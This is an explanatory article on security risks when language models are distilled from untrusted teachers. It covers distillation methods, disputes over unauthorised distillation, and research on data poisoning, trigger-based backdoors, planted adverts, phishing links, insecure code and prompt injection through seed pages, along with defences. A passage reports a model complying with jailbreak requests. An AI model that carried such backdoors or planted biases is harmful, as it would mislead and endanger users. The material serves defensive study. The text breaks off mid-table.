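# Security risks of distilling from untrusted teacher models

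## How a student learns from several teachers, and who can interfere

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher supplies the examples or scores that the student learns from. Engineers adopted the method mainly to make models smaller. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight student that learns from a larger, more complex teacher, so that a device such as a phone can run a model with much of the teacher's ability.

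Distillation has a wider use with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer can put thousands of questions to a strong model, keep the answers and train a different model on them. Researchers call model-written training text "synthetic data". The student picks up part of the teacher's skill for much less than it would cost to build that skill from raw data. It can also pick up anything else in the answers, such as factual errors, a political slant, careless code or a behaviour that somebody planted.

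A company that distils its own model knows how it made the teacher. Many developers instead distil models built by other companies, without having seen the training data or being able to inspect how the models work. The student's safety then depends on people the developer doesn't control, at several stages from the first prompt to the last test.

### From prompts to a tested student

The developer starts by sending the teachers prompts, which are questions or tasks. Many developers attach seed text, such as a web page, a manual or a few sample questions, to give the teachers material to work from. The teachers write answers, and the developer scores them and drops the poor ones, using simple rules, human readers or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or filters text). The developer then merges the remaining answers into one training set, a step called aggregation. Aggregation can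 be as simple as joining the files end to end or as strict as keeping only the answers on which several teachers agree. Training usually starts from a base model, meaning the model as it stood before this round, and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs resemble the training set. Finally, the developer tests the student and decides whether to release it.

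Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) give a concrete example in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* Most of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They began with a large collection of web pages and, in their standard set-up, kept only those that a classifier relying on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. A small version of Google's Gemma 3 then rewrote the pages as tutorials, question lists, tables or mathematics problems. Each experiment covered about 10.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed the rewritten text with an equal amount of unaltered web text, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on the mixture, and tested it on twelve benchmarks.

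A model from Meta helped to choose the training text, and a model from Google rewrote it before the student trained on it. The original pages came from the open web, where anyone can publish. The twelve benchmarks covered general knowledge, reading, reasoning, language understanding, mathematics and tables, which suited a study of data quality, but a developer who runs only tests of this kind will not find a planted behaviour.

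### Three forms of distillation

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position t, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. The context cₜ is the prompt plus the answer so far. In that context, the teacher gives token v probability T(v | cₜ), and the student gives it probability S(v | cₜ). Training lowers a number called the loss, and the three forms of distillation differ in how they compute it.

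In text distillation, which papers often call sequence distillation, the student sees only the text the teacher wrote. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

Loss(text) = −Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

In words: the loss is large wherever the student gave a low probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote.

Probability distillation, or logit distillation in most papers, also uses the probabilities behind the text:

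Loss(probability) = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) · log( T(v | cₜ) / S(v | cₜ) )

The loss is large wherever the student's next-token probabilities, taken over the whole vocabulary, differ from the teacher's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it. The tokens yₜ now come from the student:

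Loss(on-policy) = Σₜ ( log S(yₜ | cₜ) − log T(yₜ | cₜ) ), averaged over answers the student writes

The loss is large when the student tends to write tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Averaged over everything the student might write, the loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with teacher and student exchanged.

Suppose, for example, that the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three tokens are possible. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne, while the student assigns 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. In text distillation, the teacher most likely writes "Canberra", and the loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The student gets no direct information about how the teacher ranked the other two cities. In probability distillation, the loss is about 0.37, and training moves all three of the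 student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student might write "Sydney", which adds log(0.40 / 0.08), or about 1.61, to the loss, so training makes the student less likely to repeat that mistake.

Developers often flatten the probabilities before matching them. Mansourian and colleagues give the usual formula, in which zᵥ is the model's raw score (its logit) for token v and τ is a setting called the temperature:

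p(v) = exp(zᵥ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / τ)

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The less likely answers then carry more weight in training, which is useful because the teacher's ranking of wrong answers holds information that the single chosen answer lacks. The probabilities can also pass on a tendency too slight to appear in any written answer, which is one reason the form of the teacher's output affects whether a hidden behaviour carries over to the student.

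Which distillation methods a developer can use depends on what the teacher's owner releases. Text distillation requires only the teacher's answers. Probability distillation requires the teacher's probabilities and normally a vocabulary that both models share, so in practice the teacher tends to be a model whose weights the developer can download. On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can score text it did not generate. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return little besides text, so their customers are mostly limited to text distillation.

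A closed model can still act as a grader. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models for tasks that included marking answers against a rubric. The marks could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat the attempts that score well. One mark for a whole answer gives the student less detail than a score for every token. But a grader shapes the student without writing any of its training text, so someone who inspects only the text could overlook the grader's influence.

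### Why developers use outside teachers, and how many do

The most obvious reason to train on another developer's model is cost. A good answer from it costs a few cents or less, while the research behind the model may have cost billions. Models also differ in what they do well, so a developer may take code from one, mathematics from another and dialogue from a third. Using several suppliers gives some protection against price rises and blocked accounts. It also seems to help by adding variety, since Niklaus and colleagues found that diverse output mattered more than consistent formatting, which is an argument for using more than one teacher.

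The same experiments suggest that the pool of usable teachers is very large. For rewriting web pages, generators with more than about one billion parameters brought little or no benefit. Students that learned from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 15.31 on the benchmarks, against 14.76 for those that learned from the version with 27 billion. The researchers also tried generators from six model families, all of them free to download. If a small free model does the job, a developer has less reason to insist on a teacher from a well-known company, and small models from obscure publishers are the ones that outsiders are least likely to have examined. (The finding concerns rephrasing. Distilling difficult reasoning is another matter, and there developers still look for the strongest teacher they can reach.)

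Niklaus and colleagues describe synthetic data as a standard part of training, and they released a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. An earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens.

Evidence that companies also train on their direct rivals' models comes mostly from the rivals. In February 2026, Lawfare reported, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Google cited one operation of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic gave the most detail, counting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese companies: more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It based the attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. When Anthropic released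 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger claim that Anthropic made in June, that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

The US government followed on 8 September with a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies find that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say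 the companies used many teachers at once, with MiniMax drawing on several Claude and Gemini models for its M2 and StepFun using at least nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the stated period and long after R1 came out. Later revisions of V3 might explain why these models are listed, but not the dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights are public, so not every listed model is closed. An error in one list does not overturn the general finding, but it makes the company-by-company lists weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

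China's government rejected the advisory within a day. The foreign ministry asked Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no public rebuttal from any of the six companies by 10 September, and said the ministry had not addressed the allegations against specific ones.

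In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied sarcastically that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have distilled, trained and launched a frontier model in a record fifteen days. However, Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, which would leave about five weeks. That is still a short time to build a whole model, though perhaps enough for a late round of training on another model's answers. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also disputed the accusation, citing a lack of evidence.

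Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the same February report that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips. The American and Chinese governments disagree about permission, scale and intent, but they largely agree that developers learn from models they did not build. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common practice among model companies worldwide and says that some American firms, which the spokesperson does not name, have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. The security problem remains even when distillation is permitted, because a developer with a valid licence knows no more about the teacher's internals than one using a fake account.

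### Who can interfere

A developer might have four teachers, A, B, C and D, answer 25,000 prompts each, then pool the answers into 100,000 examples for one student. This is a modest project, the same size as the single operation that Google reported. If 1 per cent of D's answers are bad, D contributes 250 bad examples, or 0.25 per cent of the pool. The developer cannot see where two teachers disagree unless both answer the same prompts.

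Data poisoning means placing content in training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker wants. That behaviour can be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a format. Without the trigger, the model seems normal. Prompt injection is text that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. It acts on a finished model while the model is in use, but in a distillation pipeline that model is a teacher whose output becomes training data, so a successful injection can also poison the student.

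A teacher's maker has the most power over it. Suppose the maker of D builds a backdoor into it and then publishes the weights or sells access. The maker controls D's training completely and can make it excellent at everything else, which is the best way to get developers to choose it. The maker may want to reach students whose developers they will never meet, or only to attack people who use D directly, in which case any effect on the student is accidental. But the maker normally doesn't control the 25,000 prompts. If none of them contains the trigger, the behaviour may never appear in D's answers, and whether the backdoor carries over then depends heavily on the form of distillation.

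Someone else may have poisoned an honest maker's data. This attacker needs much less access, perhaps a few documents among the billions that the maker of C collected. The finished teacher can behave exactly like one whose maker added a backdoor deliberately. But C's maker, unaware of the poisoning, will tell the developer in good faith that the model is clean, and will be wrong even if it has signed a contract, has a good reputation or is based in a country with a friendly government.

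A provider may also spoil its answers to make copying less profitable. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers. Such a provider can alter answers for individual accounts as it sends them. It isn't targeting the people who will eventually use the student, but the altered answers may still affect them. The teacher's public test scores are a poor guide to what a suspected account receives, because the testers may get different answers. A legitimate developer whose traffic looks suspicious could get the altered answers by mistake.

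Developers sometimes buy access to a provider's model through a reseller. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", as well as aggregators that pass requests on to many models, and Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whoever relays the traffic could read it, substitute a cheaper model or rewrite the answers, whether or not anyone has yet done so. A developer who buys through such a channel therefore cannot be certain that teacher B is the model they paid for.

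Someone who writes a web page can interfere without access to any model, as long as a crawler collects the page and the developer uses it as seed text. The page may contain a prompt injection, or false claims that a teacher then rewrites in clean, confident prose. Using four teachers helps against a single bad teacher, since D supplies only a quarter of the examples, but it helps much less against a bad page. If the developer gives the same pages to A, B, C and D, one writer can affect the outputs of all four, and those outputs may even agree on the falsehood.

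Finally, there may be no attacker. A teacher may be biased, write insecure code, or help too readily with dangerous requests, and a student that imitates it well will tend to do the same. The student may also fail to learn the teacher's good behaviour. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It gives no measurements, but if all 100,000 prompts are coding tasks, for example, the answers contain hardly any refusals, so the student has few examples from which to learn to refuse.

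Sometimes a developer slants a model on purpose. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train models that steer conversations away from those subjects. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, and other developers use them as teachers. Their students could inherit the evasions even if nobody had tampered with the teacher.

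## Judging how much bad content a teacher will add to the data

Anyone who reads a teacher's answers closely can spot some kinds of bad content, such as an advert in a product summary, a wrong figure, a political slant, or code that makes a password easy to guess. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much of this content a teacher will supply. The estimate depends as much on the questions the developer plans to ask as on the teacher.

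### Estimating the dose

If a teacher contributes N answers to the training set and a fraction r of them are bad, the teacher adds N × r bad examples. In the running example, D answers 25,000 of the 100,000 prompts. If 2 per cent of D's answers contain planted content, D adds 500 bad examples, or 0.5 per cent of the pool.

The rate r is not a fixed property of the teacher, because planted content usually attaches to a subject. Let q be the share of prompts on that subject, a the rate of bad answers to those prompts, and b the rate everywhere else. Then

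r = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose D recommends a particular shop in 80 per cent of its answers about shopping and never mentions it otherwise. If 2.5 per cent of the prompts concern shopping, r is 0.025 × 0.8, or 2 per cent, which gives the 500 bad examples. A developer building a shopping assistant who sends D only shopping questions would get 20,000 bad examples, while one who sends only mathematics problems would get none.

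The share of bad examples in the whole pool can understate the problem. If each of the four teachers receives 625 shopping questions and A, B and C answer theirs honestly, the pool holds 2,500 answers about shopping, 500 of which carry the advert. A student that reproduced its training data faithfully would then recommend the shop in about one shopping answer in five, even though only one example in 200 across the pool is bad.

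### Number or share

Adding clean data lowers the share of bad examples but not their number. Another 900,000 clean answers would reduce D's 500 bad ones from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent of the pool. Asking all four teachers for ten times as many answers would keep the share at 0.5 per cent but raise the number to 5,000. It therefore matters whether an attack depends on the share of bad examples or on their number.

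For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models got more clean text, as is normal. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

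The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what most distillation projects do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and varied the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the size of the pool in the running example. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

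All of these planted behaviours wait for a trigger. Souly and colleagues call them a narrow subset of possible backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They did not test a bias that appears on ordinary prompts, and there are grounds to expect a different result. A trigger is normally absent from clean examples, so no amount of clean data contradicts what the poisoned examples teach about it. An advert does meet contradiction, because every honest answer to a shopping question teaches the student to leave the shop out. For visible bias, then, the figure to watch is probably the share of bad answers among those on the same subject. (Phantom Transfer, an attack that the section on filtering describes, also depends on share.)

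That is an inference, and until someone runs the same experiment with ordinary biases, developers should record both figures for each teacher. Dilution may weaken a slant that honest answers contradict, but developers can't count on it to weaken a backdoor.

### Why ordinary poison mostly vanished

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how much planted content appears in a poisoned model's answers when the attacker can't choose the developer's prompts. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2 per cent of them poisoned. They then asked the model new questions from the same public collections and counted the answers that contained the planted content. This content included hostile remarks about a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant e, and praise for one technology company. They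 also tested five known backdoor methods.

The teacher often learned the poison but rarely reproduced it in its output. One model gave the false value of e in every test designed to elicit it, yet only 0.22 per cent of its synthetic answers contained the error. Liang and colleagues put the general rate for ordinary poison below 0.1 per cent, but their detailed results range from zero to 1.10 per cent. In D, 0.1 per cent would be 25 bad examples and 1.10 per cent would be 275.

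Their explanation is that hardly anyone asks about the poisoned subject. In more than 4.3 million questions from three public datasets, the share that touched a given poisoned subject ranged from 0.00 to 0.24 per cent. That share is q in the formula above. Even if a teacher gave a bad answer to every such question, a q of 0.24 per cent would put only 60 bad answers among D's 25,000. More poison can raise a but not q, so Liang and colleagues argue that even a poisoning rate of 40 per cent would not help the attacker. (The 1.10 per cent result is higher than any of these shares, which suggests that the rarity of the subject isn't the whole explanation.)

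The attack that gives the paper its name raises b instead. The attacker places the planted sentence inside training answers to unrelated questions, so the teacher learns to insert it almost anywhere. The poisoning rate was still 2 per cent, but the most effective versions put the remark about the politician into 85.64 per cent of synthetic answers, the false constant into 62.38 per cent and the praise for the company into 87.82 per cent. Combined with the older backdoor methods, the attack raised the share of poisoned synthetic answers from less than half a per cent to between 22 and 79 per cent.

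Liang and colleagues then used each model's answers to train the next, for five generations. Ordinary poison faded sharply after the first model, but the purpose-built version held steady and even grew somewhat stronger.

The attack's success depended heavily on where in an answer the attacker put the sentence, and one simple placement reached only 1.30, 0.16 and 0.36 per cent for the three visible plants. The attack also tended to weaken the teacher's original behaviour. In one test of planted refusals, the success rate fell from 100 to 58 per cent, although a mixture of old and new poison restored it. A high rate also makes the attack easy to notice. If most of a teacher's answers contain a remark about the same politician, a developer who reads ten will almost certainly see it. The versions that blended the sentence into the surrounding text still reached at least 14 per cent of answers,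 so a sample of 30 would very probably include one. A patient attacker might accept a much lower rate to stay hidden.

### Why another experiment found the opposite

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) got ordinary-looking poison to pass from teacher to student with very few examples. Their attacker is one contractor, or a few, among the many people who write training examples for the teacher. The attacker controls neither the rest of the teacher's training nor any part of the student's. The teacher's maker is therefore honest and unaware of the problem, like C's maker.

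The researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. In the main experiment, 25 of those examples (0.25 per cent) were summaries of product reviews that also promoted an invented shop. A 2-billion-parameter student then learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, including the review summaries. The poisoned teacher advertised the shop in 69.4 per cent of its review summaries and the student in 76.9 per cent. Neither advertised it in any other task, clean versions of both models never did, and general-knowledge scores barely changed.

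A broader version of the attack used 50 poisoned examples spread over many tasks. On the tasks used for distillation, the teacher inserted adverts in 69.2 per cent of answers and the student in 73.6 per cent. On tasks neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted them in 5.6 per cent of answers and the student in 33.4 per cent.

The 7.5-point gap between teacher and student in the main result is weak evidence by itself that students amplify the bias, because over three runs the result varied by 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But the jump on unfamiliar tasks is too large to be noise, and the student was also more biased than the teacher with other pairs of models and with every other bias the team tested. The rate rose from 82.8 per cent in the teacher to 92.2 per cent in the student for phishing links, from 75.8 to 88.5 per cent for a weakness in code that generates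 passwords, and from 58 to 77 per cent for imports of an unverified software library.

The dose helps to explain that jump. The teacher saw 50 adverts among 10,000 examples. If the teacher's test rate also held for the data it wrote, the student saw about 3,460 among 5,000. A student that finds adverts in most of its lessons, whatever the task, has good reason to treat them as part of answering. In the narrower attack, review summaries made up a tenth of the student's prompts, which implies roughly 350 adverts: 7 per cent of the training set, but nearly 70 per cent of the summaries. The student's behaviour ended up close to the rate within the task, as the shopping example would predict. (The researchers also tried higher poisoning rates, but they kept the size of the dataset fixed, so number and share rose together and the experiment can't separate them.)

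Both teams' results fit the same formula. Liang and colleagues planted ordinary poison on subjects that make up at most 0.24 per cent of general-purpose questions. Chaudhari and colleagues let the attacker draw poisoned prompts from the student's own mix of tasks, so q was 10 per cent in the narrow attack and 100 per cent in the broad one. The difference between the results also looks larger than it is because Chaudhari and colleagues report the rate within the affected tasks, while Liang and colleagues report it across all answers.

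The amount of bad content depends heavily on whether an attacker can guess what a developer will ask the teacher. A correct guess is quite plausible for a project that uses a popular public set of prompts or builds a coding assistant, and less so for a private project with unusual prompts. If the attacker guesses right, a narrow project is more exposed than a broad one, because most of its prompts will be on the topics the attacker poisoned.

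### Answers that a provider spoils on purpose

A provider that wants to discourage copying faces an obstacle that other attackers don't, because its paying customers may read the same answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed an early way around this in *Undistillable*. They trained image classifiers, which they called nasty teachers, to keep their top answer right while pushing their probabilities away from those of a normal classifier. The nasty teachers lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy, so an accuracy test would have given little warning. Students that learned from their probabilities ended between 1.72 and 67.57 points below the same networks trained with no teacher. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 69.12 to 1.55 per cent. Because the probabilities cause the damage, these results provide little evidence about students that see only text.

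In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested a cruder measure that does work on text: the provider replaces a fraction of its answers with plausible but deliberately wrong ones. The test used Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, and 10,000 prompts in mathematics, code and general conversation. The student's developer did no filtering.

| Answers corrupted | Student's maths score (%) | Student's code score (%) | Student's conversation score (1–10) | Relative drop in the provider's own maths score |
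|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 3.8% |
| 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 12.8% |
| 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5% |

The corruption hurt honest customers more than the copier. At 30 per cent corruption, the provider's own mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500. That small drop is probably noise, as are the small changes on the code test, which has only 164 problems. Conversation scores fell with each increase in corruption, but more than half of the total drop came with the first 5 per cent. The judge was the same model that the student started from, so the absolute scores may be unreliable.

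The 25 adverts had much more effect than the 3,000 wrong answers, probably because the adverts all taught the same thing. Wrong answers to thousands of different problems are wrong in different ways, so a student that can already do some mathematics has no single pattern to copy. A count of bad examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the examples have in common. Jiang's result comes from one pair of related models and three benchmarks, and it does not show that a provider repeating one particular error would do as little harm.

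A more refined defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words so that its reasoning harms a student trained on it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harm lasts. They trained students on altered answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for each correct answer to mathematics problems. The low, mild and high levels of alteration cut the teacher's own performance by about 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests, in per cent.

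| Text used for distillation | 0.5B student after distillation | 0.5B student after reinforcement learning | 3B student after distillation | 3B student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low alteration | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild alteration | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
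| High alteration | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's title fits the results for the smaller student, a 0.5B Qwen model, better than those for the larger one, a 3B Llama model. Reinforcement learning erased the effect of low and mild alteration in the smaller student. But it also took the base model to 40.3 per cent without any distillation, so this student had little to gain from a teacher. The larger student did benefit from unaltered answers, and in its case the damage persisted. After low or mild alteration, it finished below the score that reinforcement learning alone would have given it. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect a worse teacher, but the developer still ends up with a weaker student.

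A student that gets no reinforcement learning keeps the whole loss, which was 7.3 points for the smaller model with mild alteration. Its developer could easily miss the loss, because the student still scored well above its base model. A fairer comparison is with a student trained on answers from a different source. This matters for legitimate customers too, since a provider may send them altered answers by mistake.

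Reinforcement learning after distillation corrects only what its reward measures. For example, a reward for correct arithmetic does not penalize a student model for a political slant or for adding an advert after a correct answer.

### Flaws in teachers that people already use

A widely used teacher can have a flaw that depends on the wording of the prompt, whether or not anyone planted it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

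The centre is part of one of the two governments in the dispute. This matters more for the political result, which required someone to decide which narratives were misleading, than for the jailbreaking result, which others can check because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Neither figure can be used to predict what a student will inherit. A developer who sends D only mathematics prompts would collect few political narratives and, having made no malicious requests, no examples of D complying with them.

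In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an irrelevant detail in a prompt can make DeepSeek-R1 more likely to write code with security vulnerabilities. With neutral wording, 19 per cent of its programs had vulnerabilities. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference.

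The measurement shows that the wording changed the quality of the code, but not that anyone intended it to. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely and hypothesized that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had caused the effect by accident.

For a developer collecting training data, the vulnerable code a teacher writes in response to neutral prompts is a larger problem than the extra vulnerabilities caused by politically sensitive wording. Suppose the developer sends such a teacher 5,000 coding tasks like CrowdStrike's, and 50 of them contain sensitive wording that raises the vulnerability rate as much as CrowdStrike's did. About 950 of the programs would be vulnerable at the neutral rate, and the sensitive wording would add about four more.

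### What a sample of answers can establish

A developer can measure a teacher's visible flaws by reading some of its answers before the full run. The sample should use prompts from the real project and go through the same account and supplier that the full run will use, because a provider or reseller can treat customers differently. For the same reason, it makes sense to keep sampling during the run.

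If 2 per cent of D's answers are bad, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and almost always at least one. If the developer finds no bad answers in the sample, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent (a later section gives the formula), but that could still mean almost 250 bad answers among D's 25,000. Lowering that limit to 25 would take a sample of about 3,000 with no bad answers.

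Random samples also often miss flaws that appear only on a rare subject. If only 0.24 per cent of the prompts concern a particular politician, 300 random answers will probably include one such prompt or none. The developer can do better by choosing subjects where someone would benefit from planting a bias, such as products, politics and security-sensitive code, and asking 100 questions on each to measure a. The developer can then count q from the existing prompts and use the formula to calculate the dose.

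All of this assumes that the reader recognises a bad answer. A solver can check mathematics, and a security scanner can catch some weak code. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the adverts appeared inside competent summaries, so a reader who checked only for accuracy would have let them through. Political slant is harder still to spot, and it helps to ask A, B and C the same questions and see where D differs. Even a careful reading of the sample won't reveal a backdoor if none of the prompts contain its trigger.

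## Choosing whether to learn from a teacher's text, its probabilities or its scores

Whether a student inherits a teacher's backdoor depends largely on the form of distillation and on trigger exposure, the share of distillation prompts that contain the trigger.

Researchers report two figures for the outcome. The attack success rate is how often a model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate is how often it does so when the trigger is absent. A student that complies with 60 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 5 per cent without it has inherited a backdoor. If the figures are 60 and 58, the student's safety training has failed regardless of the trigger, which is serious but much easier to find.

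### The belief that distillation removes backdoors

Yoshida and Fujino proposed distillation as a defence against backdoors in 2020, as *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A new student starts without the backdoor, and if the developer's data contain no trigger, it trains only on the teacher's normal behaviour. In 2021 Ge and colleagues built a backdoor for image classifiers that survived distillation. But the attacker had to know exactly which data the student would train on, as *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) notes, so the attack was easy to regard as a special case.

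Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether backdoors pass from teacher to student during distillation. They trained ten image classifiers, each with a different backdoor that worked on at least 94 per cent of triggered images, and distilled each one into a smaller classifier. The backdoors mostly failed to transfer when the students learned from 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher had trained on. The attack success rate in the student stayed below 10 per cent for eight of the ten backdoors and never exceeded 17.8 per cent.

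Developers don't always have such images, because the original data may be private, but several "data-free" methods work without them. Hong and colleagues tried three of these methods. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with a success rate above 90 per cent.

Two of these methods create images on which teacher and student disagree, because those images teach the student most. The two models also disagree on images containing the trigger, since the teacher assigns them to the attacker's chosen class and the student doesn't. These methods can therefore produce images resembling the trigger even though nobody supplied it. The remaining method cuts patches from a single large photograph, so the teacher doesn't influence their content. Backdoors still transferred to the student, which means that the teacher's probabilities for unfamiliar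 images were enough to transfer them.

A developer who lets a teacher language model write the questions as well as the answers gives it a similar influence over the inputs. The same risk therefore probably applies, though Hong and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

They also built a defence, anti-backdoor data-free distillation. It shuffles some of the teacher's internal channels and checks whether the teacher's prediction for an image stays the same. Predictions for ordinary images tend to change because they depend on many channels, while a backdoor relies on only a few. The method therefore treats an image as suspicious if its prediction stays the same, and either avoids generating such images or gives them less weight. Late in training, it can also search for a small pattern that changes the student's answers to most images, then train the student to ignore that pattern.

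With one of the data-free methods, the defence cut one backdoor's success rate from 96.9 to 0.7 per cent, but another's only from 96.8 to 33.3 per cent. The students lost between 2.9 and 11.3 points of accuracy across the ten backdoors. With the photograph patches, one student lost 20 points. The defence also requires access to the teacher's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use it.

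### What passes when no prompt contains the trigger

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of learning from text with learning from probabilities in language models, in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which the teachers did 98.5 to 100 per cent of the time. They then trained two students from each teacher, one the same size as the teacher and one smaller, on the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions or its continuations of 3,000 lists of numbers. The students learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities for that text, and saw no examples of the backdoor.

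For comparison, the researchers trained separate teachers on questions from two multiple-choice science benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and tested whether that knowledge passed to students in the same ways. The figures below are percentages averaged over the four students.

| What the student learned from | Triggered refusals, trigger that transferred best | Triggered refusals, average of four triggers | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score |
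|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 26.3 | 72.7 |
| Text, ordinary questions | 1.1 | 1.3 | 31.1 | 75.9 |
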